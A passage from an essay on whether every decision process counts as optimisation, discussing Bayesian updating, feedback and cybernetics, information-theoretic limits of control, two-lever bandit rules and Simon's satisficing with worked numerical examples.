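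The narrow view still requires us to find the objective, which is hard in a brain. Heitzig notes that "humans have a utility function" could mean three things: that someone could in principle measure how good a person's life is, that an observer can describe the person as a maximiser, or that the brain stores a function and tries to maximise it. Only the third would satisfy the narrow view. Heitzig wants to see evidence that brains contain such a function, and reports that several senior psychologists doubt it.

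Finding a score inside a system would not show that the system chooses the option with the highest score. The network in the chess program Leela has an output that estimates the chance of winning from any position, separate from the output that ranks moves. In 97% of the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected, this estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move the network preferred. Anyone who took the estimate for the network's objective would have wrongly predicted which move it preferred in those puzzles.

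### Reasoning and learning

In the 2020 discussion that Kaj_Sotala started, Demski gave examples of intelligent processes that are not best understood as optimisation, including logic, updating beliefs and learning.

A step in a logical argument is valid because it follows from the premises, not because it scores higher than other conclusions. For example, "there is curry" follows from "if it is Friday there is curry" and "it is Friday". Finding a proof often takes a great deal of search, as a defender of the broad claim can reply, but a rule makes the proof valid, and it would be just as valid if someone had stumbled on it.

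Demski describes Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, as "proportional response". Suppose a diner thinks there is a 60% chance that today's soup is lentil and a 40% chance that it is tomato. She then smells cumin, which she would smell on half of lentil days and a quarter of tomato days. She multiplies 0.6 by 0.5 and 0.4 by 0.25 to get 0.3 and 0.1, so lentil now has a probability of 75% and tomato 25%. She adjusts the probability of each hypothesis in proportion to how well it predicted the smell, rather than picking the best one and dropping the other.

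Demski grants that we can think of updating as optimisation up to a point. One way is to score each possible set of new beliefs by how well it fits the evidence, minus a penalty for how far it has moved from the old beliefs. With the standard choices of score and penalty, 75% and 25% score highest, at −0.92. Staying at 60% and 40% scores −0.97, and being certain of lentil scores −1.20. Unlike a function made up to fit one diner's habits, this one works for any evidence. But the diner only multiplied and divided, so Heitzig's distinction applies to her too, because she got the same result as a maximiser without maximising anything.

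*Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, by Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens, connects beliefs and optimisation more closely. It proposes that intelligent behaviour is adaptive control driven by minimising uncertainty, with accuracy as a central idea. This might be a good account of why animals gather information, but updating beliefs does not always reduce uncertainty. If the diner had started 80% sure of lentil and then smelled basil, which is four times as likely with tomato, she would have ended up at 50% for each. Evidence reduces uncertainty on average, but a good reasoner has to accept evidence that increases it.

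Training a neural network usually minimises its errors on a set of examples. Demski argues that designers limit this optimisation because they want the network to do well on examples it has never seen, which they can measure only indirectly. Some add a penalty for complexity, which just gives the training a different function to minimise. Others use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and Demski thinks this is harder to describe as optimising a function. A defender of the view that every decision process is optimisation could answer that designers are optimising when they keep the techniques that generalise best. That is at least selection, but it describes the designers' choice of technique and does not explain what the technique does.

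Gordon Seidoh Worley agreed that optimisation is not a useful way to think about logic and Bayesian updating. His reason was that they operate on our map of the world, while optimisation is about making the world itself more likely to be one way than another. If he is right, Demski's examples don't count against the claim about decisions.

The reply does not fit well with Worley's broad use of "optimisation". A diner's beliefs are part of the world, and changing them changes what she orders. If optimisation covers anything that makes one outcome more likely than another, it should cover the change in belief that made her order the soup. The reply works better with the narrow sense, in which someone could form beliefs without optimising and then optimise when choosing what to do.

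But people can respond proportionally when they act, too. Suppose the left-hand queue in the canteen is faster on 75% of days, and a diner who knows this joins it on a random 75% of days. She ends up in the faster queue 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), compared with 75% if she always went left. Her rule is a decision process because it turns her beliefs into a probability for each action, but she does not always choose the queue she thinks is more likely to be faster.

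## Why would refusing to optimise mean ignoring feedback?

The diner who joins the left-hand queue on 75% of days must have learned that it is usually faster. If she learned this by standing in both queues, the results of her past choices now affect what she does. Worley proposes that there is optimisation wherever there is a feedback loop, so she would count as optimising. If he is right, a person who wants to stop optimising has to stop responding to results.

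### Hiding the results

To say that an agent pushes the world in some direction, we need a baseline, and the best one for this argument is the same agent with the results hidden from it. Suppose an agent optimises if good results happen more or less often than they would if it couldn't see the results. Ben orders soup whatever happens, so hiding the results from him would change nothing, and by this definition he does not optimise. The definition gives content to the claim that refusing to optimise means ignoring feedback, but a defender who adopts it has to give up the claim that every decision process is optimisation.

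According to this argument, an agent that responds systematically to results is more likely to repeat an action after some results than after others. Those results then become more frequent, whether they are good or bad. The only way for the agent to avoid making some results more frequent is to act the same way whatever the results are.

This argument is better than the original because it does not require the agent to have a goal, compare options or form beliefs. It would apply to a worm that turns left more often after finding food on the left.

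### Two levers

Suppose a machine has two levers. The left lever pays £1 on 70% of pulls and the right lever pays £1 on 30%. Three people who don't know these odds play for a long time. Jonas tosses a coin before each pull to choose a lever. Kira pulls the same lever again after a win and switches after a loss, and Leo does the reverse.

| Player | After a win | After a loss | Share of pulls on the left lever | Average payoff |
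|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | Tosses a coin | Tosses a coin | 50% | 50p |
| Kira | Repeats | Switches | 70% | 58p |
| Leo | Switches | Repeats | 30% | 42p |

At the left lever, Kira has a 70% chance of winning and staying there. At the right lever, she has a 70% chance of losing and moving to the left. Either way, she pulls the left lever next with probability 0.7, so her average payoff is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Leo pulls the right lever 70% of the time for the same reason.

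Kira's rule comes from statistics. In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, Robbins (1952) imagined someone who tosses one of two biased coins at a time and receives $1 for each head. He compared Kira's rule, which is to keep the same coin after heads and switch after tails, with a rule that ignores results, such as picking one coin at random and sticking to it. In the worst case, someone following Kira's rule earns about 17 cents less per toss than someone who knows which coin is better, while someone who ignores results earns 50 cents less.

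Robbins also found a rule that does as well in the long run as knowing which coin is better. The player tries each coin on fixed occasions, which become rarer over time, and otherwise tosses whichever coin has the higher average so far. With our levers, this would bring the average payoff close to 70p. The more thoroughly a player uses the results, the further they can move the average payoff away from 50p.

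Most people respond less rigidly than Kira and Leo. Let w be the chance that someone switches levers after a win, and l the chance that they switch after a loss. They leave the left lever with probability 0.7w + 0.3l and the right lever with probability 0.3w + 0.7l. Over a long run they leave each lever equally often, because nobody can leave the left lever twice without going back to it in between. Their share of pulls on the left lever is therefore

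(0.3w + 0.7l) ÷ (w + l)

Someone who switches after 40% of wins and 60% of losses pulls the left lever 54% of the time and averages 51.6p, so even a weak response has an effect. The share is exactly one half only when w = l, which means that the person ignores the results. (If w and l are both zero, the person never switches, and everything depends on the first choice.)

The same holds for any two levers that pay at different rates. The chance of leaving the first lever minus the chance of leaving the second is the difference between their payoff rates multiplied by (w − l), and this is zero only when w = l. So the argument is correct for people who follow rules of this kind.

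### Responses that cancel out

The formula applies to players who treat both levers alike, and Mina does not. She switches only after a win. At the right lever she switches after every win, but at the left lever she switches after only 3/7 of her wins, chosen at random. She leaves the left lever with probability 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3, and the right lever with probability 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Because these are equal, she spends half her pulls on each lever and averages 50p, as Jonas does, even though she clearly responds to results.

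A defender can answer that this balance is a coincidence. If the left lever starts paying out on 80% of pulls, Mina leaves it with probability 0.8 × 3/7, or about 0.34, and still leaves the right lever with probability 0.3. Her share of pulls on the left lever falls to about 47%, and she averages 53p while Jonas averages 55p. If the levers instead swap their original payoffs, she spends 84% of her pulls on the left lever, which is now the bad one, and averages 36p.

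Nobody could have known to use the fraction 3/7 without knowing the odds. If the odds changed, Mina would have to track them and adjust the fraction to stay balanced, which would mean using feedback to steer towards an even split.

But some ways of responding to feedback don't change the average payoff, whatever the odds are. Noah plays in rounds of two pulls, one on each lever. If he wins on the last pull of a round, he starts the next round with the left lever, and if he loses, he starts with the right. His results determine the order of his pulls, but exactly half of them are always on the left lever, so his average payoff is the same as Jonas's for any pair of levers.

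Noah's results do change the order in which he pulls the levers, so the defender can still say that he pushes something. But the same is true of any response, because if an action depends on a result, then by definition some combinations of result and action are more frequent than they would be otherwise. The argument was supposed to show that responding to results changes how often good results happen, and Noah's responses don't change that.

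### Purpose and negative feedback

Noah responds to feedback without steering. The opposite claim, that nothing can steer without feedback, is older. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classified behaviour by what an object does to its surroundings, rather than by how it works inside. They called behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the object has some definite relation to another object or event.

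The essay grew out of a wartime project. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between how things are and how they are meant to be. Engineers had long used this principle in steam engine governors and domestic thermostats. The new suggestion, which also reflected the thinking of the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, was that the same analysis covers machines, animals and people.

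Rosenblueth and his co-authors argued that only some machines have a purpose. A roulette wheel is designed to have none. A clock is useful and orderly but moves towards no final condition. A torpedo that seeks its target does have a purpose, because signals from the target correct its course. Engineers call this correction negative feedback, since it works against the error. Positive feedback adds to whatever is already happening. In Wiener's 1948 description, quoted by the Open University, the difference between the intended motion and the actual one becomes a new input that brings the two closer together.

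Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, describes negative feedback as a circle in which a mechanism receives information about the result of its action, works out a correction from the distance to a goal, and acts to reduce that distance. The usual example, though not one the 1943 essay uses, is a thermostat, which turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. *Selection vs Control* adds that real thermostats represent the target temperature explicitly, but that we can imagine similar devices in which no single part does.

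To see what the feedback contributes, suppose there are two heaters. Each keeps a room 30 degrees warmer than the air outside if it runs all the time, and proportionally less if it runs part of the time. One is on a timer that runs it half the time. The other has a thermostat set to 20 degrees.

| Outside | Room with the timer | Room with the thermostat | How long the thermostat runs the heater |
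|---|---|---|---|
| 15 degrees | 30 degrees | 20 degrees | 17% of the time |
| 5 degrees | 20 degrees | 20 degrees | 50% of the time |
| −5 degrees | 10 degrees | 20 degrees | 83% of the time |

Both heaters make the room warmer than it would otherwise be, so both optimise in the broad sense, even though the one on a timer uses no feedback. But only the one with a thermostat brings the room to the same temperature in all three kinds of weather.

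Even this does not strictly require feedback. A third heater could have a thermometer outside the house and a fixed formula that sets how long it runs based on the reading. It would also keep the room at 20 degrees, although it never measured the result of its heating. If someone opened a window, though, the room would get cold and the heater would not respond. A system needs information about its circumstances to reach one target as they vary, but feedback is only one source of that information.

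Rosenblueth and his co-authors allowed for cases like this. They wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because "some signals from the goal are necessary at some time". But the signals can stop before the action starts. A snake has to see a frog before striking at it, but the strike is probably too fast for anything the snake sees on the way to alter the movement, so the snake acts in an open loop.

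The essay also points out that feedback can make things worse. Suppose a machine follows a moving light, and whenever it is off course it corrects by half the error. An error of 1 metre shrinks to 50 centimetres and then to 25. If it corrects by two and a half times the error, it ends up 1.5 metres off on the other side, then 2.25 metres off on the first side, and swings more and more widely until it loses the light. The essay compares the machine to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When they lift a glass of water to drink, the hand swings further and further from side to side until the water spills.

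If the essay is right that purpose requires feedback, then something that never receives signals from a goal cannot have a purpose. But the argument about refusing to optimise depends on the converse, that anything that responds to feedback is optimising. Rosenblueth and colleagues did not claim this, and one reason to doubt it is that a machine's own corrections can make it swing away from its target.

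### How much can feedback add?

Physicists have worked out a limit on how much a controller can gain by using information. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), measured control by how far it reduces a system's entropy, which here means how uncertain the system's state is. A thermostat reduces the entropy of a room's temperature, for example, because the temperature could have been almost anything without it. Their theorem is that

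entropy removed with feedback ≤ the most that open-loop control can remove + information gathered

The last term, mutual information, measures how much less uncertain we would be about the system's original state if we knew what the controller did. It is zero for an open-loop controller.

The simplest example is a single bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and so has 1 bit of entropy. The controller can leave it alone or flip it. If it does either without looking, the bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it reads the bit first and flips it only when it is 1, the bit always ends up as 0. The controller has gathered 1 bit of information and removed 1 bit of entropy, which is the most the theorem allows.

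| Available actions | Does the controller read the bit? | Chance that the bit ends up as 0 | Information gathered | Entropy removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave or flip | No | 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Leave or flip | Yes | 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Leave or flip | Yes, but it misreads 10% of the time | 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Set to 0 | No | 100% | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The last row shows that not looking isn't enough to avoid steering, because an agent with a reset button can make the outcome certain without any information. In the theorem, this is part of what open-loop control can achieve. If the only possible actions merely rearrange the states, as flipping does, an agent that gathers no information cannot make the result any more predictable. But many ordinary actions are more like pressing the reset button. Locking a door makes it certain that the door is locked, whether or not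 anyone checked it first.

Touchette and Lloyd's proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* shows where the limit comes from. The controller does the same thing every time it receives a particular reading, so for that reading it is an open-loop controller that starts with a less uncertain system. It can therefore remove no more entropy than the best open-loop controller could. Averaged over all the readings, its only advantage is the reduction in initial uncertainty, which equals the information it gathered.

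The theorem sets only a maximum, and a controller can gather information without benefiting from it. Suppose the bit is already 0 in 90% of cases and the controller misreads it 10% of the time. Its readings give it about 0.21 bits of information. If it flips the bit whenever it reads a 1, the bit still ends up as 0 in 90% of cases, just as it would if the controller ignored its readings and left the bit alone.

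For some systems, though, a controller needs information even to stop things getting worse. Touchette and Lloyd consider chaotic systems in which every available action magnifies small errors. If each step doubles the error, the controller has to gather at least 1 bit per step to keep the error from growing. Similarly, someone balancing a broom on one hand would drop it if their eyes were shut and they had no feeling in the hand.

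The theorem allows one bit of information to improve a result by more than one bit, though it is easy to misread as ruling this out. *Proof Explained* gives an example of a system that can be in any of 32 states, like a dial with 32 positions. A player names a position. If the guess is right, the dial goes to zero, and if it is wrong, the dial jumps at random to one of the 31 other positions.

Suppose the player knows that the dial is in one of two equally likely positions, so its entropy is 1 bit. A player who can see the dial names the right position and removes that bit. A player who cannot see it guesses wrongly half the time, and the final entropy rises to about 3.5 bits. One bit of information therefore changes the final entropy by about 3.5 bits. The theorem still holds because its open-loop term covers the best result from any starting point, not just the actual one. If the dial always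 started in the same known position, a player could send it to zero without looking, so the open-loop term is 0 bits.

A locked control panel makes the difference much larger. Suppose a panel has 1,000 switches in random positions and a button that turns them all off, but the button works only after someone enters a four-digit code. Someone who guesses the code has a one in 10,000 chance of being right, so they remove a tenth of a bit of entropy on average. Someone who knows the code removes 1,000 bits, although the code contains only about 13.3 bits of information. So an agent that pays little attention to its surroundings may still have a large influence on them.

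An agent can also remove entropy without achieving its goal. Suppose it rains on half of all days and someone wants to go out in suitable clothes. She always succeeds if she looks out of the window first, and always fails if she never goes out. The result is equally certain in both cases, so a measure based on entropy scores them the same. The theorem is therefore about how predictable an agent can make the world, and only indirectly about whether the agent gets what it wants.

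The original result concerns a single action. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes that a similar limit applies to repeated actions, at least for a system's physical entropy. It also mentions work on living cells, where the number of signalling events limits how well a cell can control fluctuations in its own molecules. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis from entropy to a broader class of costs, which partly answers the objection about goals.

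### Loops without optimisation, and optimisation without loops

In the discussion Kaj_Sotala started, Demski had several objections to Worley's proposal that feedback loops are what make something optimisation. Demski first asked which kind of feedback Worley meant. If Worley meant only negative feedback, all optimisation would keep something at a fixed level, as a thermostat does. But someone who wants as much money as possible has no fixed level to return to.

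If Worley meant to include positive feedback, the definition would cover things that do not look like optimisation. Demski's example was snow on a planet with plenty of water. Snow reflects sunlight, so a snowier planet absorbs less heat and gets colder, which produces more snow. If each degree of cooling leads to another half a degree, an initial fall of 1 degree grows to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2 degrees.

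The loop would double a rise in temperature in the same way, because melting snow exposes darker ground. It magnifies any change without pushing the temperature towards a particular value, which is a good reason not to call it optimisation. Demski was less certain and thought it might be fine to call it optimisation. The answer could also depend on how strong the feedback is. If each degree of cooling led to more than one further degree, the planet would keep cooling until snow covered it, and a snow-covered planet might then be a target under Flint's definition.

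Demski's other examples were of optimisation without a feedback loop. One was guess-and-check search, in which a program tries options at random and keeps the best. Each guess is independent of the others, so finding a good option does not help the program find a better one. This example is not entirely convincing, because the program uses its results to decide which option to keep, and without them it would have to pick blindly. So even without a loop, it depends on feedback in the sense of information about past actions that affects later ones.

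The better example is an agent steering towards a goal too distant for anyone to measure, such as a flourishing civilisation spread across the galaxy. The agent could not check its progress by looking at the result. Demski considered the reply that the feedback loop is inside the agent's head, where it keeps looking for better plans. But the agent might instead have a hard-wired policy that happens to lead to the goal. It would still react to its surroundings, but so does a rock, so reacting is not enough to make a feedback loop. Demski thought this should count as optimisation because the world ends up in a state that would be very unlikely by chance.

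Suppose a robot has to get through a maze with ten junctions, each with a left and a right turn, and only one sequence of turns leads to the exit. The robot has no sensors and follows a fixed list of ten turns. If the list is correct, the robot reaches the exit every time, while a robot that turned at random would reach it once in 1,024 attempts on average. The first robot therefore has 10 bits of optimisation power, even though it receives no feedback.

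A defender of the feedback argument can reply that someone probably made the list, like Ivo's table of chess moves, by searching earlier: they explored the maze and wrote down what worked. This fits the 1943 essay's claim that signals from the goal need only arrive at some point.

The reply explains why the robot succeeds, but it does not help someone who wants to stop optimising. The robot already ignores all feedback, so to stop it from reaching the exit we would have to take away its list as well. Similarly, a person who resolved to ignore all future results would still have the habits and knowledge they had gained from earlier ones. Kira could pull the levers for a year, notice that the left one pays more often, and then resolve never to respond to a result again. If she pulled the left lever for the rest of her life, she would average 70p, which is more than she ever earned by responding.

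### What survives

The argument is right about a limited class of agents. If someone treats their options alike, follows a fixed rule for repeating or switching after each result, and starts without knowing which option is better, they can move their average payoff away from 50p only by responding to results. The argument is also right that feedback makes steering far more reliable. If the two levers are equally likely to be either way round, any fixed sequence of pulls averages 50p over the two arrangements, whereas Kira's rule earns 58p in each.

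Ignoring feedback is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding optimisation in the broad sense. It isn't necessary because Noah uses his results on every round without changing what he earns, and it isn't sufficient because the robot in the maze reaches its target without using any results. It becomes sufficient if we define optimisation by comparing how an agent does with and without seeing its results, but only because that definition doesn't count the robot as optimising.

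The diner who was ill on Monday after eating the soup has more choices than the original argument allowed. She could respond to that feedback by sitting at a different table on Tuesday or by writing about the soup in her diary, and neither would change her chance of being ill again. To leave that chance as it was, she only has to keep Monday's illness from affecting how often she eats the soup.

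## What would an agent that did not optimise look like?

A diner who doesn't let Monday's illness affect how often she eats soup has stopped using that feedback to protect herself. But she may still compare the dishes by price, and her orders still make some lunches more likely than others. To find out whether any agent could avoid optimising in every sense, we can ask whether each of six candidates, starting with a rock, maximises something under some description, pushes the world towards some state, searches for the best option, or responds to feedback.

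The answer to the first question is yes for all six candidates, because we can always assign 1 to whatever a candidate does and 0 to everything else, and Stahl's method covers random behaviour. So only the other three questions can distinguish between the candidates.

### A rock, a die and a timetable

A rock barely has a decision process, though we could say its policy is to stay put in every situation. It searches for nothing, and the results of staying put yesterday do not affect what it does today. Whether it makes any outcome more likely depends on the baseline. A rock on a pile of papers makes them more likely to be there tomorrow than they would be without it. But like the bottle cap, it does not bring back a sheet that has blown away.

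Dev is a more interesting candidate because he does make decisions, by throwing a die. He doesn't search or use feedback, and he steers the choice of lunch no more than a random pick would. But random choices can have a predictable result. Suppose Dev presses one of ten buttons at random every minute, and one button locks a door while the other nine do nothing. After 50 presses there is a 99.5% chance that the door is locked. If someone unlocks it, Dev will almost certainly lock it again within the hour.

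Dev, the buttons and the door therefore meet Flint's definition of an optimising system, with a locked door as the target. But Dev has no preference about the door, so we could change the target only by rewiring the buttons.

Random choices can even have good results. *Satisficing*, a research survey by Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), mentions a 1993 study by Gode and Sunder of "zero-intelligence" traders, who act at random within their budgets. Markets of these traders still allocate goods efficiently, which means roughly that the goods go to whoever values them most. No trader aims at this, so the explanation must lie in the budgets and the rules of the market.

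The third candidate is Olga, who has soup on Mondays, a sandwich on Tuesdays and curry for the rest of the week, whatever happens. She doesn't search, and she will have soup next Monday even if it made her ill this Monday. She should count as refusing to optimise according to the argument about feedback, but she still optimises in the broad sense, like the heater on a timer, because her timetable makes soup on Mondays certain.

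### Has the optimising moved to whoever chose the rule?

A rule can be more flexible than a timetable because it can take the situation into account. "Soup on cold days" depends on the temperature but uses no feedback from earlier lunches, while "never reorder a dish that made me ill" does use feedback. Someone can follow either rule, or a habit, without comparing the options.

A defender of the broad claim can object that whoever chose the rule did the optimising, and sometimes that is true. Suppose a dietician compared a hundred timetables and gave Olga the one with the most protein for the money. The dietician searched, and Olga is using the result, just as Ivo uses his table of chess moves. If the dietician also checks Olga's health every month and revises the timetable, the two together respond to feedback, although Olga alone does not.

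In other cases nobody searched. Olga might have drawn the timetable out of a hat, or copied it from a colleague who had done so. We can often tell these cases apart by asking what would make the timetable change. If the price of curry doubles, a dietician who cares about value for money will probably write a new timetable, but one that came out of a hat will stay the same.

Even when somebody did search, the search was part of their decision, not Olga's. The defender also cannot keep attributing the optimising to ever earlier choices. If the dietician chose her method of comparing timetables by comparing several methods, she needed a method for that comparison too. She has not lived for ever, so at some point she must have used a method she did not choose by searching. She may have learned it from a teacher or been born with it. If we trace it back through her teachers and ancestors, we eventually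 reach natural selection or an accident, and neither is anyone's decision.

### Simon's satisficer

The economist Herbert Simon proposed the best-known alternative to looking for the best option. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he objected that standard theories require too much of people. To maximise expected utility, someone has to know what each action might lead to, attach a probability to each outcome, and rank all the outcomes on a single scale. Simon saw no evidence that people do this when their choices are at all complex.

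Simon suggested a scale with only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer of at least that much. Psychologists call the dividing line an aspiration level. Simon named the strategy "satisficing" the following year.

One objection is that any sensible seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. Simon replied that a seller may never have both offers at once, because offers often arrive one at a time and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next. He added that rating offers only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory may be a reasonable approximation if money beyond a certain point adds little to the seller's satisfaction.

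Satisficing can save a great deal of work. Simon estimated that there are about 10²⁴ ways to play the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, in the middle of a chess game. He tried satisficing on two such positions, looking for a move that led to a clearly won position rather than for the best move, and had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

The aspiration level can also change. In Simon's account it rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so the search is likely to end. More persistent people respond to scarcity by looking in more places before they lower their standards. Satisficers use feedback whether or not their level changes, though those with a fixed level use it only to decide whether to keep looking after the last offer.

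Simon also allowed a separate level for each quality that matters, so someone choosing a job need not work out how much salary a pleasant climate is worth. *We Are Optimizers*, an essay defending optimising, includes an example for comparing the two approaches. An engineer gives three road surfaces the following scores.

| Quality | Porous asphalt | Hot-rolled asphalt | Concrete |
|---|---|---|---|
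| Drainage | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Ease of paving | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Durability | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

If the engineer requires at least 0.6 for each quality, only hot-rolled asphalt qualifies, and she can choose it without weighting the qualities. To optimise, she has to decide how much each quality matters. With the essay's weights of 70% for durability, 20% for drainage and 10% for ease of paving, concrete scores highest, at 0.70 against 0.66 for hot-rolled asphalt. With equal weights, hot-rolled asphalt would score highest. The essay is right that people can optimise once they have weights, even rough or intuitive ones.

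In the critical essay *Satisficing*, Richardson (2009) agrees that agents often cannot optimise because they must trade off values with no common measure, but calls this insight relatively banal. The insight still counts against the claim that every decision is a search for the best option, even if it is banal as a theory of how to choose.

There is some evidence that people satisfice. In their survey, Artinger and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Caplin, Dean and Martin in which people worked out the value of each option from a set of positive and negative numbers. Their behaviour best fit a satisficing model, in which people examine options one by one and stop when they find one above their aspiration level. Artinger and colleagues also note that people searching this way generally choose the best option they have seen so far.

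A satisficer with a fixed aspiration level can end up with the best option so far without comparing one option with another. The first option to reach the level must be better than all the earlier ones, because they fell short of it. The result follows automatically from the fixed level, even though it may sound like optimising.

### Does satisficing serve a wider aim?

Slote (2009) reports in *Two Views of Satisficing* that many philosophers think satisficing makes sense only as part of a larger plan to optimise. Michael Byron is one of them. In *Satisficing and optimality*, Byron (1998) argued that the common view that rationality is only about finding means to the ends we already have cannot consistently allow people to choose means that are merely satisfactory.

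In his introduction to the essay collection *Satisficing and Maximizing* (2004), Byron describes an argument that satisficing is not a distinct strategy. Some feature of an option must make it good enough, and that feature has to justify the choice. Suppose a driver buys a car because it is reliable and comfortable enough, although a better one is for sale elsewhere. If she prefers the better car, she needs a reason not to buy it, perhaps because she would rather save the time and money. But once we count that preference too, the car she bought was the best choice overall.

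According to Tucker's *How to Think About Satisficing*, Byron does not reject satisficing entirely, because he accepts that someone can reasonably settle for less of one good to get the most of another. For example, a person might buy an adequate car quickly to have more time for the rest of her life.

Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, agrees that this is often why satisficing is rational, but denies that it makes satisficing a kind of optimising. He imagines someone walking along a cafeteria line looking for a nutritious and reasonably tasty meal. A satisficer takes the first meal that is good enough. A subtle optimiser stops when the chance of finding a better meal, multiplied by how much better it would be, is worth less than the time and effort of looking further. The two may choose the same meal, but for different reasons and with different information.

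He also mentions a friend, Jay Rosenberg, who listed the features he wanted in a house and resolved to buy the first one that had at least 85% of them. The first house he saw had exactly 85%, and he bought it without estimating his chance of finding a better one.

Tucker distinguishes two kinds of people who knowingly take less than the best. Mary wants as much of something as she can get but accepts less because something else matters to her, such as another person's rights. Suzy wants only enough. Tucker calls only Suzy a satisficer, and thinks most arguments for satisficing really defend people like Mary.

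*We Are Optimizers* has a good test for someone like Suzy. Moe has five offers for his house, each 20% higher than the last, and he can accept any of them immediately. He cares only about the price. If the lowest offer is £100,000, the fourth is £172,800 and the fifth is £207,360. Suppose he takes the fourth because it is enough. The essay argues that this is irrational, because his reason for preferring the fourth offer to the third is an equally good reason for preferring the fifth to the fourth. Tucker thinks the main objections to this kind of satisficing fail, but he also knows of no good argument for it.

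Moe does not optimise, whether or not he is rational, because he knowingly turns down the option that scores highest by the only standard he cares about. If Byron's argument is correct, Moe's decision is a mistake, but it is still a decision. An argument that all rational choice is optimising therefore cannot show that all choice is optimising.

A defender could still say that Moe has a hidden preference, such as one for modest prices. *We Are Optimizers* does something similar with an example from the philosopher Patricia Greenspan. While on holiday on the Italian Riviera, Greenspan had the chance to go to Rome. She thought she would be happier in Rome but was content to stay.

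The essay supposes that she has seven days left, that each day is worth 10 units on the Riviera and 12 in Rome, and that the journey takes a day and causes 2 units of hassle. Going to Rome is then worth 6 × 12 − 2 = 70 units, and staying is worth 7 × 10 = 70, so staying is optimal after all. If the hassle had been 1 unit, staying would have been a mistake. The tie therefore depends on a hassle figure that the essay chose rather than measured. The essay concludes that whether someone is optimising depends on the logic of their decision, not on which option they choose.

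### When is "good enough" the best rule?

An example makes the idea of a hidden optimum precise. Suppose a seller receives offers one at a time, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each offer costs her c to obtain, and she accepts the first offer of at least r. What should r be?

If she already has an offer of exactly r, one more look has a probability of 1 − r of finding something better. When it does, the new offer is better by (1 − r)/2 on average. The expected gain from another look is therefore (1 − r)²/2. She should go on while this is more than c and stop when it is less, so the best level is the one for which

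c = (1 − r)²/2

For any level r, the average offer she accepts is (1 + r)/2, and she needs 1/(1 − r) looks on average to find one she accepts.

| Level r | Cost at which this level is best | Average result if a look costs 0.02 | Average result if a look costs 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

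A level of 0.8 is best when each look takes 0.02 off the result, and a level of 0.6 is best when each look takes off 0.08. In both cases the average result equals the level. Simon proved something similar in the appendix to his 1955 article, where the best minimum price to accept on any day is the price the seller can expect to get by waiting.

His seller may also have a deadline. If looking is free but the seller has to accept whatever arrives on the fourth day, we can work out which offers to accept by starting from the last day. The last offer is worth 0.5 on average, so on the third day the seller should accept anything above 0.5. The last two days are then worth 0.625 on average, so the seller should accept anything above that on the second day. The same calculation gives a level of about 0.695 for the first day.

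The same reasoning works for buyers. According to *Search*, an economics text, if prices are spread evenly between a and b and each visit to a shop costs c, a buyer should accept any price up to a + √(2c(b − a)). When prices range from £10 to £20, this limit is £12 if a visit costs 20p and £14 if it costs 80p.

Artinger and colleagues report that optimal search often means taking the first option that meets a set standard. In one well-known problem, an employer interviews candidates in random order and has to accept or reject each one on the spot. To have the best chance of hiring the best candidate, the employer should reject roughly the first 37% and then hire the first who is better than all of those rejected.

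So the best rule for an optimiser may be exactly the rule that a satisficer follows, but this alone does not establish that satisficers optimise. Suppose Priya always accepts the first offer of 0.8 or more. An observer can say that she is optimising and that each look must cost her 0.02. But the observer could have found a suitable cost whatever level she used, because the cost that makes a level optimal falls from 0.5 to 0 as the level rises from 0 to 1. If we have no other evidence about her costs, calling her an optimiser adds nothing to what we know about her beyond the level itself.

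The claim that Priya is optimising becomes testable if we measure the cost of a look separately and then change it. When the cost rises from 0.02 to 0.08, an optimiser lowers her level to 0.6 and gets 0.60 on average. If Priya keeps hers at 0.8, she gets only 0.50. The observer might reply that she secretly enjoys looking, so her true cost is still 0.02, but then no behaviour could count against the claim. The calculation shows that satisficing can be optimal in the right circumstances, but not that satisficers are optimisers.

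Priya also needs much less information than an optimiser, because she only has to compare each offer with 0.8. To calculate the best level, she would have to know the cost of looking and how likely each possible offer is. Simon made the same point about his seller, who would need "virtually complete information" about future offers. He thought a seller without it would start with a high price, watch what offers came in and adjust.

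Used-car dealers do much the same. Artinger and colleagues describe research on online car sales in which nearly every dealer set a high initial price and lowered it at fixed intervals until the car sold. A standard economic model of the whole market fitted the average and spread of prices but, unlike this simple rule, did not predict how dealers changed their prices over time. The rule also explained why a dealer might price two almost identical cars differently when one had been on sale longer.

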